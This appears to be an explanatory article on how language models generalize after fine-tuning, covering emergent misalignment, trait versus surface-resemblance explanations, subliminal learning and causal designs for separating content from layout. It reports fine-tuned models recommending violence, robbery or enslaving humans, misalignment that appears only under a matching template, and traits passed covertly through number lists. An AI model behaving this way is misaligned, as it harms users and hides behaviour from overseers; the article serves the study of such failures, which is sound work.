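# Separating surface similarity from deep causes in studies of how language models generalize

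## What a generalization study claims

In a generalization study, researchers train or prompt a language model with one kind of data and measure its behaviour on another. They run these studies because companies adapt models to narrow jobs, such as writing code or answering medical questions, and then release them to people who ask about many other things. If the model's behaviour changes on prompts that differ from the training data, researchers call this transfer. They can detect transfer mostly by counting answers, but explaining it is harder because a set of training examples has many properties, and any of them could have produced the change.

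The best-known case is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrowly harmful data. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in January 2026. They trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

### Fine-tuning, test prompts and scores

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. A company first sets these by training on an enormous body of text, and then trains further to turn the network into a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning is one more round, usually far smaller, on examples that pair a prompt x with a response y. It adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

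L(θ) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ),

which means raising the probability of each token of the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The sum commonly runs over the response alone, as it does for Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. The prompt still conditions every term. So the loss specifies what should follow these particular prompts and leaves open what should follow any other. That gap is where transfer happens, and where the arguments about it start.

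To measure transfer, researchers give the fine-tuned model test prompts. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) calls a subject area "out-of-domain" if the training data do not represent it. A model draws its words at random according to their probabilities, so the same question can get a harmless answer once and an alarming one the next time. Researchers therefore typically sample 50 or 100 answers to each question and report a rate.

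A second language model, the judge, grades the answers so that people don't have to read them all. It scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, whether it is safe and well-meaning) and again for coherence. Betley and colleagues introduced the convention of counting an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold is meant to exclude rambling answers from a model that fine-tuning has damaged but not made malicious. Domingues and colleagues calculate the misalignment rate as a share of the coherent answers and compare it with the same model's rate before fine-tuning.

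The rate is less precise than its decimal places suggest. It changes with the choice of questions, judge and thresholds, as Domingues and colleagues warn. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) checked their judge against human scores for 200 answers and found a rank correlation of about 0.60, where 1 means that both ranked the answers in the same order. That is good enough for comparing large groups of answers but poor for scoring individual ones.

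Some studies also look inside the model at its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. Unlike the weights, activations change with the prompt. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space and measure how close two prompts are. They can also look for an activation direction, a vector that they take to represent a concept or trait. Adding this vector to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering, shows whether the direction affects the answers.

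### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, the user asks for help with Python code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole that the user doesn't want and isn't warned about. The researchers then asked the model questions such as how to make a quick buck and what it would do as ruler of the world.

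According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of the paper, the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time, as intended. Unexpectedly, the fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. Some answers proposed that artificial intelligence should enslave humans, and others recommended violence. Training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user requested for teaching purposes, did not have this effect in the original tests.

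The 20% rate comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterward because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When they repeated the experiment, they found the effect again in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 openly available models, both very large, showed it consistently across two training runs.

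Emergent misalignment also occurs with training data other than code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects, and found more misalignment than after fine-tuning on insecure code. When asked how to make money fast, one model fine-tuned only on bad car-maintenance advice suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

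### Two explanations of the same result

The trait explanation is that training shifted a general trait that the model represents internally, something like malice or harmfulness, and this trait affects its answers to all kinds of prompts. The resemblance explanation is that the model learned to behave harmfully on prompts with certain features, and does so again when test prompts resemble the training data. The resemblance may be in wording, layout, length or the kind of request.

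Wang and colleagues argue that a trait explains the generalization. They compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many separate features. Several of the features that fine-tuning had strengthened corresponded to unsavoury characters, and the researchers named the most influential one the "toxic persona". Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, report misalignment rates of up to 62% from steering individual features in previously well-behaved models.

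A further argument comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model gets only a numerical reward for each answer and no sample answers to copy. Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for bad advice and again saw broad misalignment. Because a single number carries very little information, they suggest that the training drew on a representation the model already had.

The trait may be less unified than its name implies. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the fine-tuned models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned. Others gave harmful answers but identified as aligned AI systems, which is hard to explain if one trait governs both behavior and self-description.

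Plenty of evidence supports the resemblance explanation by showing that trivial features of a prompt can set off the wrong behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13. It replied that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The model could do the sum, but something about the question had set off a habit of contradicting the user. In another model, whose training data is public, the researchers could often trace such habits to accidental patterns in the training examples.

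Li and colleagues applied the idea to emergent misalignment. Using activations from before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the training data. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the answers to it were after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation is strong, but two prompts can lie close together in activation space because they have similar meanings, not only because they look alike.

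The resemblance explanation also has a weakness. The insecure-code data trained models to write bad code, yet the models talked about enslaving humanity. Resemblance can explain *when* a model misbehaves, but to explain *what* it then does, one has to add that the model learned something broader than the examples contained. With that addition, the two accounts begin to overlap. Domingues and colleagues regard the question as open, partly because supporters of each account have used different data, models and training set-ups.

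### What each explanation predicts for an unfamiliar prompt

Suppose someone sends the model trained on insecure code a long, rambling email about a quarrel with a landlord and asks what to do. The email has almost nothing in common with a Python exercise. If training shifted a general trait, a malicious reply should still be much more likely than before fine-tuning, but if the behaviour depends on resemblance to the training data, the risk should fall back towards its old level as prompts become less similar to that data.

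The comparison only works on prompts where a harmful reply is possible. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found higher misalignment rates on prompts that leave more room for a coherent bad answer. A question about a risky investment leaves far more room than a request to summarize a passage of mathematics, so an absence of misaligned replies to the summary request would not be evidence against a general trait.

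In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) came close to the comparison one would want by fine-tuning GPT-4o on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the same questions included an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, as in the coding data, the rate rose to 25.0%.

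For these models, a forecast based on resemblance would have been better. But their misaligned answers went well beyond insecure code, so the models had learned something general that appeared only in the right setting. The result also does not carry over directly to the original experiment, where the training data were all insecure code and the model misbehaved without any template.

Researchers can also easily misjudge how unfamiliar a prompt is. Askin and colleagues built a grid of three topics (medicine, finance, sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique, summarization), trained a model on harmful answers from one cell at a time, and tested it on all the cells. Misalignment spread more readily to a new topic with the same task than to a new task on the same topic. A developer who trained on medical advice and tested on financial advice might therefore overestimate how far the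 test was from the training data, because the task, which mattered more than the topic, stayed the same.

### Forecasting behaviour in use

A developer can test a model on a few thousand prompts before release, but users will then send it many millions. If a general trait causes the model's behavior, a modest but varied test gives a fair estimate of the risk across all prompts. If the behavior instead depends on how closely a prompt resembles the training data, a test that finds no problems is informative about little beyond similar prompts, and it is sensible to search for prompts that trigger the behavior.

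Existing forecasts do not remove the difficulty. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models in many ways and found that the rate of unsafe answers inside the training domain, p, predicts the rate in another domain, q, by approximately a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, and α and β are constants for a given pair of domains. The transform stretches rates near 0 and 100% so that a line can fit them. The fit was very close (R² = 0.97) for training on medical advice and testing on do-it-yourself advice. However, someone has to measure the line for each pair first. Each domain was also a set of questions about an everyday topic, so a good fit across them is compatible with either explanation.

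Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict misalignment from the training data before any fine-tuning. Leading models asked directly for a forecast did about as well as chance. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, was right 48.8% of the time on a balanced set of cases. A system built for the task reached 69.7%. The researchers also used the system's signals to remove suspect examples from a real training set. The retrained models usually did better on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear, so the improvement may have depended on the kind of prompt.

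In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. For types of disallowed content whose frequency later changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. The figure was 54% for the company's usual test prompts, which it selects because they provoked bad behaviour before. Test prompts that resemble real use evidently provide information that hard ones don't.

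Harmless behaviours can spread too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT acquired a fondness for goblin metaphors. Training had rewarded them under an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. Yet during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions. The habit was heavily concentrated where it had been learned but also spread beyond it, and a forecaster using only one of the two explanations would have missed one of these patterns. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) later trained models to mention goblins under various instructions. The habit spread widely from some, including a plain "You are a helpful assistant", and stayed confined to others.

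### The same problem in medicine

Unintended differences between datasets can decide the outcome of a study. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made a model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then retrained it on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to cure it, and it resisted a second attempt to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent quick cure largely disappeared.

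Epidemiologists face this problem when patients who take a preventive drug also smoke less, exercise more and see a doctor more often than patients who do not. If the patients who take the drug live longer, the cause may be the drug or the habits. A researcher who fine-tunes a model has the advantage of choosing the treatment, but the harmful content in the training data still comes with a certain layout, length and style of request. Comparing the model before and after training measures only their combined effect.

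## Surface similarity and deep causes defined

Researchers need a rule for telling content from surface so they can separate the harmful content of training data from its layout, length and style. One rule is to rewrite a text without changing its meaning and count whatever changed as surface. This can include wording, layout, length and register (how formal or chatty a text is). Two texts have surface similarity if they are alike in any of these respects.

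A deep cause is a property of the training data's content that produces the transfer and keeps producing it when the surface changes. In the insecure-code experiment, the Python syntax and the layout of the requests are surface features. The deep cause may be that the assistant secretly harms the person it is supposed to help. If so, training on examples of secret harm written in ordinary prose should change the model in much the same way.

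Surface similarity is a relation between two texts, and anyone can measure it before training a model. To call something a deep cause is to make a claim about what would happen if someone changed the training data, and establishing that claim takes an experiment. Low surface similarity between two texts does not show that a deep cause links them.

### Surface and structure in human analogies

Psychologists arrived at a similar distinction by asking why people fail to use solutions they already know. A standard test is the radiation problem, in which a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with X-rays, but rays strong enough to kill it would also kill the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. In earlier experiments, only about 10% of students found this unaided. About 30% found it after reading a story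 about a general who captures a fortress by sending small units along several roads, and about 75% did once the experimenter hinted that the story might help.

In *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, Holyoak and Koh (1987) varied the two kinds of similarity independently. Students read a story about someone who repairs a lightbulb by pointing several weak beams at the filament. They then tried the radiation problem, which involves treating a tumour with X-rays, first without a hint and then with one. The beams in the story were either lasers, which resemble X-rays, or ultrasound, which resembles them less. The reason for using weak beams either matched the one in the radiation problem (a strong beam would break the glass) or did not (none of the machines could produce a strong beam).

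| Story | Solved before the hint | Solved in total, with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Lasers, weak machines | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, weak machines | 13% | 47% |

Before the hint, the type of beam and the reason for using it mattered about equally. With the hint, the type of beam made almost no difference (68% against 64%), but the reason still mattered (78% against 54%). Surface similarity seems to have helped students think of the story, while structural similarity also affected whether they could use it. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) predicted a similar division from a general theory of analogy. The lightbulb experiment had only about 16 students per group, and the ultrasound stories also described a different kind of damage to the bulb, so the comparison between beams was slightly confounded.

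If Holyoak and Koh had compared only the first story with the last, they would have seen a large difference (69% against 13%) but could not have told how much each kind of similarity contributed to it. An experiment that trains a model on one dataset and tests it on one set of questions has the same problem.

They defined a feature as structural if it is causally relevant to reaching the goal, here destroying the tumour safely. The type of beam is irrelevant to that goal, yet it strongly influenced what the students did. In language models too, a surface feature may well cause behaviour to transfer. Calling it "surface" only means that it is not part of the content.

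### Measuring surface similarity

The simplest measure of lexical overlap is the Jaccard index. It divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The questions "How do I make money quickly?" and "How do I make bread quickly?" share five of their seven distinct words (how, do, I, make, quickly), so the index is 5/7, or about 0.71. "What is a fast way to get rich?" means nearly the same as the first question but shares no words with it, so the index for that pair is 0.

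The Jaccard index gives "how" as much weight as "money". TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects this by multiplying a word's count in a text by log(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. If 5,900 of 6,000 coding tasks contain "Python", each occurrence gets a weight of about 0.02. If only six contain "landlord", each occurrence gets about 6.9. Two texts then count as similar if they share rare words. BM25, a formula that search engines use to rank documents, also reduces how much each repetition of a word adds to the score and adjusts for document length, so that long documents don't score higher just because they contain more words. It is also used as an alternative to influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to a model's answer, because it takes less compute.

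A difference in length or layout can decide a result, as Rao and colleagues found for length and Dubiński and colleagues found for layout. None of these measures is designed to detect such differences, so researchers also count tokens and label each prompt's format, for example as a multiple-choice question or a code template.

A change labeled as format can also change content, though. Turning a question into multiple choice can leave its meaning almost intact, but turning a request for advice into a request for a summary changes what the user wants. So when Askin and colleagues varied the task, they changed content as well as form.

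Many researchers use embedding similarity instead. A neural network converts each text into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how alike the texts are. Paraphrases usually score high, which is an advantage of this method. But texts with the same words and different meanings often score high too, so the cosine does not show whether two texts share a meaning or only words.

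### How much wording remains inside a model

One might expect a model to discard the exact words as it processes a text, leaving mostly meaning in its later layers. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this with sets of three sentences: an anchor a, a paraphrase p, and a distractor d that reuses most of the anchor's words but means something else. The questions about money, riches and bread would make such a set. A layer passes if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

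dist(a, p) < min{dist(a, d), dist(p, d)}.

Versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 made errors at every depth, though fewer in the later layers. Two models trained specifically to produce embeddings were nearly perfect when the distractor changed a name or another entity. They did much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or swapped who did what to whom. Embedding models are therefore least reliable for texts with almost the same wording but subtly different meanings, which a study of surface similarity most needs to tell apart.

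The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to identify each original word. The probes did worst around the middle layers, which were also the layers where shared words misled the similarity measure most. Failure to read the words from a layer is therefore weak evidence that they have stopped mattering there. (A probe for some other property can also succeed for the wrong reason, by tracking the prompt's format.)

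In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested whether shared wording or shared meaning makes a model's activations more similar. They collected sentences for each of 407 ambiguous words, such as "bank", and paired them so that the word, the meaning, both or neither matched. In all nine models, a shared word produced more similar activations than a shared meaning did. In the largest, Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning.

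They measured activations at the ambiguous word itself, where its form probably matters most, so the comparison may exaggerate how much wording affects a model's treatment of a whole prompt. In GPT-2 the advantage of the shared word also shrank considerably in later layers. The shared word still affected the sparse autoencoders that researchers use to find traits. Between 18% and 36% of the features active for ambiguous words responded about equally to both senses. One feature was automatically labeled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale" but was active on 47.5% of all inputs, including sentences about feet and churches.

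A transfer can depend on an internal representation without having a deep cause, since the representation may partly encode words. Wang and colleagues' "toxic persona" feature could therefore be a detector of certain words, though this argument doesn't show that it is. Finding the feature and giving it a plausible name doesn't settle the question.

A representation can be linked to words without being shallow. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads, components that pass information between tokens, whose output translates into a word describing the task. For example, some heads produce "cities" when a prompt asks for a country's capital. On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or only gave examples such as "Korea: Seoul". Copying the heads' activity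 from either kind of prompt into one without instructions improved the answers by similar amounts. The criterion for including a head was lenient (one matching word among its top ten, in at least a tenth of the prompts), but the copying experiment suggests that these representations persist when the prompt's format changes completely.

### Subliminal learning

Some transfer fits neither definition well. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model acquires a trait from data that have no apparent connection with it. For example, researchers instruct one copy of a model, the teacher, to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They then fine-tune another copy, the student, on those lists without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often answers "cat". *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank,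 Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that this procedure raised the share of cat answers from 2.0% to 67.7% in Qwen2.5-7B.

Researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format, which removes any mention of cats. They also train a control student on numbers from a teacher that was not given the instruction, as in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), to check that training on number lists in general does not increase a model's preference for cats.

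If the numbers are associated with cats in meaning, a different model should also be able to learn the preference from them. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, give the example of a teacher that writes more nines because cats proverbially have nine lives. Blank and colleagues found that different models generally could not learn the preference. When they trained Qwen on numbers from a cat-preferring OLMo, another openly available model, Qwen's rate of cat answers was 1.2%, compared with 2.0% before training. When they trained OLMo on Qwen's numbers, its rate went from 1.5% to 1.7%. Even smaller and larger versions of Qwen2.5 learned essentially nothing from the 7B version's numbers. However, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found weak transfer between different base models.

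A teacher model can also pass a trait to a student through ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a teacher paraphrase text while preserving its meaning, and the student picked up two of five traits strongly. The researchers could not entirely rule out that these paraphrases differed subtly in meaning from neutral ones.

A trait that passes through the choice of numbers or synonyms is carried by the surface, by the definition above. But surface similarity between training and test prompts can't explain the transfer, because a list of numbers looks nothing like a question about animals. A deep cause doesn't fit either, because the effect does not survive changes to the surface. Hadley and Gultepe cite earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys it.

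Blank and colleagues explain the effect as steering. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a fairly constant direction. This shift makes the teacher write about cats and, through accidental features of that particular network, slightly alters which numbers it generates. Filtering removes the text about cats but leaves the altered numbers. A student with the same weights can reproduce those numbers by learning the same shift, which also gives it the preference for cats. When the researchers removed the shift while the teacher was generating text, students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of its preference, so this direction accounts for much but not all of the effect.

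Hadley and Gultepe tested the role of these accidental features by adding random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student. If the numbers had depended on learned associations with cats, the noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. That supports one part of the steering account, but another of their results conflicts with it. When the teacher's preference came from a written instruction, they found no clear cat direction in the student, and training a single vector on the numbers did not reliably pass on the preference. They used mostly different models and calculated the cat direction differently, which might explain why they didn't find it, but the vector result is harder to reconcile with the steering account.

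The numbers do identify the trait if the right model reads them. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the instruction that would make the original model most likely to produce a given set of numbers. In 18 of 20 runs, the instruction they recovered named the correct animal. The method works because the average loss under a candidate instruction s, when the true one was s*, equals a constant plus

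D_KL( p(y | x, s*) ‖ p(y | x, s) ),

a measure of how far the two resulting distributions of answers differ, which is zero when s = s*. This complicates the definition of surface similarity, because "same meaning" has to be the same for some reader. To a person, one list of random numbers is as good as another, but for the model that wrote them, the lists carry information about the instruction.

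The training method also affects the outcome. Feng and colleagues trained student models on the same 25,800 lists with different methods. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights produced 3% cat answers, while training a rank-1 adapter, a very small add-on to the weights, produced 87%. Neither the surface nor the content of the lists can explain this difference.

Surface similarity can nevertheless determine whether the preference appears. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, each time with a short instruction that introduced the model as ChatGPT. With the same introduction at test time, the student named the wolf in up to 97.9% of its answers. That student did so in 13.0% of answers without an introduction and 0.9% when introduced as Qwen. The student learned the preference from the numbers,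 but how often it expressed the preference depended on an introduction unrelated to wolves.

### From shared words to shared structure

The reason for transfer can also change as a model learns. In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) fine-tuned models on a single altered sentence and measured which other sentences this affected. One test used the English ending *-er*, which forms a noun in "teacher" and a comparative in "taller". After training a model to replace "taller" with "tall" in one sentence, they checked where else it had become more likely to drop the ending. They expressed the effect as a change in log-odds, where 0 means no change.

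In an untrained version of the model RoBERTa-large, with random weights, the change spread only between words that shared a token. The average effect between those words was 2.6 when they were of the same type and 3.3 when they were of different types. Without a shared token, it was close to zero. In the trained model, the change spread to words of the same type (1.73 on average) but hardly at all to words of the other type (0.003), even when they shared a token (0.04).

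Copies of another model, Pythia 1.4B, saved during training show when such a shift can happen. The researchers altered sentences like "I know who the man liked", in which "who" stands for the missing object of "liked". They compared the effect on other sentences with a missing object and on near-identical ones without, such as those beginning "I know that the man liked". After 512 training steps, the effect was about the same on both and depended mainly on how much the possible next words overlapped. By step 2,000 the effect had begun to differ between the two kinds of sentence, and by the end of training it was much stronger on those with a missing object.

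These experiments tested grammar in fairly small models, so the timing may be quite different for a trait such as harmfulness. But the pattern of transfer between the sentences changed even though the sentences, and so the words they shared, stayed the same. Someone who finds that transfer follows shared words in a small or briefly trained model should therefore repeat the test on a more capable model before assuming the same is true there.

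## Three causal roles that surface similarity can play

Researchers who suspect that layout, wording or length explains a transfer often call that feature a confounder. In epidemiology, a confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, such as healthy habits that make patients both more likely to take a preventive drug and less likely to fall ill. In a fine-tuning experiment, a confounder would have to influence both which training data a model received and how it behaved afterwards.

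Because the researchers choose the training data themselves, the difference between the original and the fine-tuned model is usually an effect of the training set, apart from chance variation.

When a model's behaviour changes after training on harmful content, the surface features of the training set may have caused some or all of the change. In that case, they are a cause rather than a confounder. Confounding can arise when researchers correlate surface similarity with behaviour across prompts, because nobody assigned the similarity. Surface similarity can also act as a gate, which has no effect alone but determines whether a learned behaviour appears. These problems need different checks, and a study can pass one while failing another.

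### A training set as a bundled treatment

A training set is a bundled treatment, an intervention that changes several features at once. Political scientists face the same problem in experiments where people read a text and then answer questions. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) explains that researchers usually want to know the effect of some property of a text, such as whether a candidate's biography mentions military service, rather than the effect of that exact text. A "codebook function" g reduces each text to that property, so g(text) = 1 if the biography mentions military service and 0 if it doesn't.

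The researchers can randomly assign biographies to readers, but they can only add military service by changing the text, which may introduce other differences. For example, if the new text also mentions a dishonourable discharge, readers may react to that.

In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer (2023) prove that randomizing texts is not enough to identify the effect of a property. In general, one must also assume that the text's other relevant properties are statistically independent of that property or have no effect on the outcome. In their invented example about campaign advertisements, only 25% of negative advertisements discuss policy, compared with 67% of the others, and discussing policy raises turnout. Negative advertisements lower turnout by an average of 8 percentage points, but a simple comparison of averages shows a drop of 10.7 points, even though viewers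 were randomly assigned to advertisements.

They also reviewed 51 articles from two leading political science journals. In 66% of the 29 survey experiments, some other feature of the text might have changed along with the one of interest. One experiment compared an ethnic appeal to vote with a control text about recycling, so the two texts differed in much more than the ethnic appeal.

A fine-tuning experiment with one harmful dataset has the same weakness. More test questions and training runs make the estimate more precise, but it is still an estimate of the combined effect of all the dataset's features. That may be enough for a company deciding whether to use that exact dataset, but predicting what a different dataset will do requires knowing which features caused the effect.

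Fong and Grimmer's remedy is to write many versions of each text. In an experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong, they combined 100 versions of a statement about earlier US commitments with other arguments. The statement raised support by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale. Many of the texts mentioned dates from the 1980s and 1990s, which could themselves have affected readers. Because the other texts didn't, the researchers could adjust for dates afterwards, and the estimate fell only to 4.7 points. If every example in a training set follows the same Python template, researchers can't adjust for layout in this way because it doesn't vary.

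### Confounding across prompts

Researchers can also compare one fine-tuned model's answers to many prompts, as Li and colleagues did when they correlated harmfulness with distance from the training data. In such a study, researchers measure each prompt's distance but do not assign it, so some other trait of the prompt may be a confounder that influences both its distance and the chance of a harmful answer.

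One candidate is open-endedness, or how much freedom a prompt leaves in the answer. Askin and colleagues found that prompts that leave more room for a bad answer tend to get more bad answers. Li and colleagues found that more open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to their three datasets of harmful advice, though not to the insecure code.

In an invented example, a test contains 100 open-ended prompts, 80 of them close to the training data, and 100 narrow prompts, 20 of them close. The model answers 30% of the open-ended prompts and 5% of the narrow ones harfully, regardless of their distance from the training data. The 100 close prompts therefore produce 25 harmful answers (24 to open-ended prompts and one to a narrow prompt), while the 100 distant prompts produce only 10 (six and four). This difference arises entirely because more of the close prompts are open-ended, and it disappears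 if one compares open-ended prompts only with each other.

The same difficulty arises whenever people study texts they did not write for the study. In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) ask whether polite complaints get faster replies. Polite complaints may also be shorter or concern different products, so an analyst has to compare polite and impolite complaints that are alike in those respects. That requires measuring the confounder or a proxy for it. An E-value can indicate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain the result.

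### Separating the effects of content and surface

To see what surface contributes in a training experiment, let Y(t, z) be the misalignment rate on a fixed set of test questions after training with content t and surface z. The content is harmful if t = 1 and harmless if t = 0. The surface is the original one if z = 1 and a different one if z = 0.

Imagine a dataset of dangerous advice about car repairs, written as chat messages. The harmless version gives sound advice. The other surface is a completed form, with the same questions and answers in labelled boxes. The test questions are chat messages about unrelated subjects. The effect of the whole bundle is Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), which splits into two parts:

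Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] + [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)].

The first bracket is the effect of changing sound advice into dangerous advice while keeping the chat messages. The second is the effect of changing forms into chat messages while keeping the advice sound. Researchers often use the model before fine-tuning in place of Y(0,0), which adds any effect of fine-tuning itself to the second bracket.

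A crossed design varies content and surface independently and fills all four combinations, as Holyoak and Koh did with their lightbulb stories. In this invented table, the two effects simply add up:

| Invented rates: additive effects | Chat messages (z = 1) | Forms (z = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice (t = 1) | 22% | 17% |
| Sound advice (t = 0) | 7% | 2% |

The bundle raises misalignment by 20 points, of which content contributes 15 (22 − 7) and surface 5 (7 − 2). Dangerous advice adds 15 points in either layout. The interaction measures any departure from this pattern:

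Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0).

It equals the effect of harmful content on the original surface minus the effect of harmful content on the other surface, so it is zero whenever the two effects are equal. In this case, it is 22 − 17 − 7 + 2 = 0.

With pure gating, harmful content has an effect on only one surface:

| Invented rates: pure gating | Chat messages (z = 1) | Forms (z = 0) |
|---|---|---|
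| Dangerous advice (t = 1) | 22% | 2% |
| Sound advice (t = 0) | 2% | 2% |

The bundle again raises misalignment by 20 points. The formula above credits all 20 to content (22 − 2) and none to surface (2 − 2). But one could just as well change the content first and the surface second:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)].

Now surface accounts for all 20 points and content for none. Neither answer is better, because the effect occurs only when both are present. The interaction is 22 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 20, which is the entire effect.

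### Why a control training set misses gating

A control training set has the suspected surface feature but not the claimed cause. In the example, it consists of sound advice in chat messages, so it estimates Y(0,1). If the effects are additive, the researcher would measure 7% and learn that chat messages alone account for 5 of the 20 points. Under pure gating, the researcher would measure 2% and correctly conclude that chat messages alone have no effect.

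Concluding that the surface doesn't matter requires Y(1,0), the result for harmful content on a different surface. If dangerous advice in forms led to a rate of 22% instead of 2%, the advice would work on either surface, but the other three cells of the table would stay the same. Only Y(1,0) distinguishes the two cases. The definition of a deep cause also requires this cell, since a deep cause has to keep producing the transfer when the surface changes.

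Real results can come close to those in the invented table. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put financial advice in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on it, and varied whether the advice was harmful and whether an instruction asked the model to continue in the same manner. When the advice was harmful and the instruction was present, 54.3% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0% in the other three combinations.

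A low value of Y(1,0) still has two possible explanations. The model trained on forms may have learned nothing general, or it may have learned to be malicious but show it only when a question is laid out as a form. Dubiński and colleagues found something like the second pattern with their Python template. The researcher can check by putting the test questions into forms as well. If the misalignment returns, it depends on whether the training and test layouts match, rather than on either layout alone. A table that varies only the training set can't show this, because Y(t, z) holds the test questions fixed.

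### Measuring an interaction

Whether there is an interaction can depend on how effects are measured. The guidelines *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* distinguish risk differences from risk ratios. Suppose the rates are 2% with neither feature, 4% with surface alone, 10% with content alone and 20% with both. On the ratio scale there is no interaction, because surface doubles the rate and content multiplies it by five, whether or not the other feature is present. On the difference scale the interaction is 20 − 10 − 4 + 2 = 8 percentage points. According to the guidelines, neither scale indicates a particular biological mechanism. Likewise, a positive interaction between content and surface doesn't establish that a model contains some kind of switch. Pure gating is less ambiguous because it produces an interaction on both scales.

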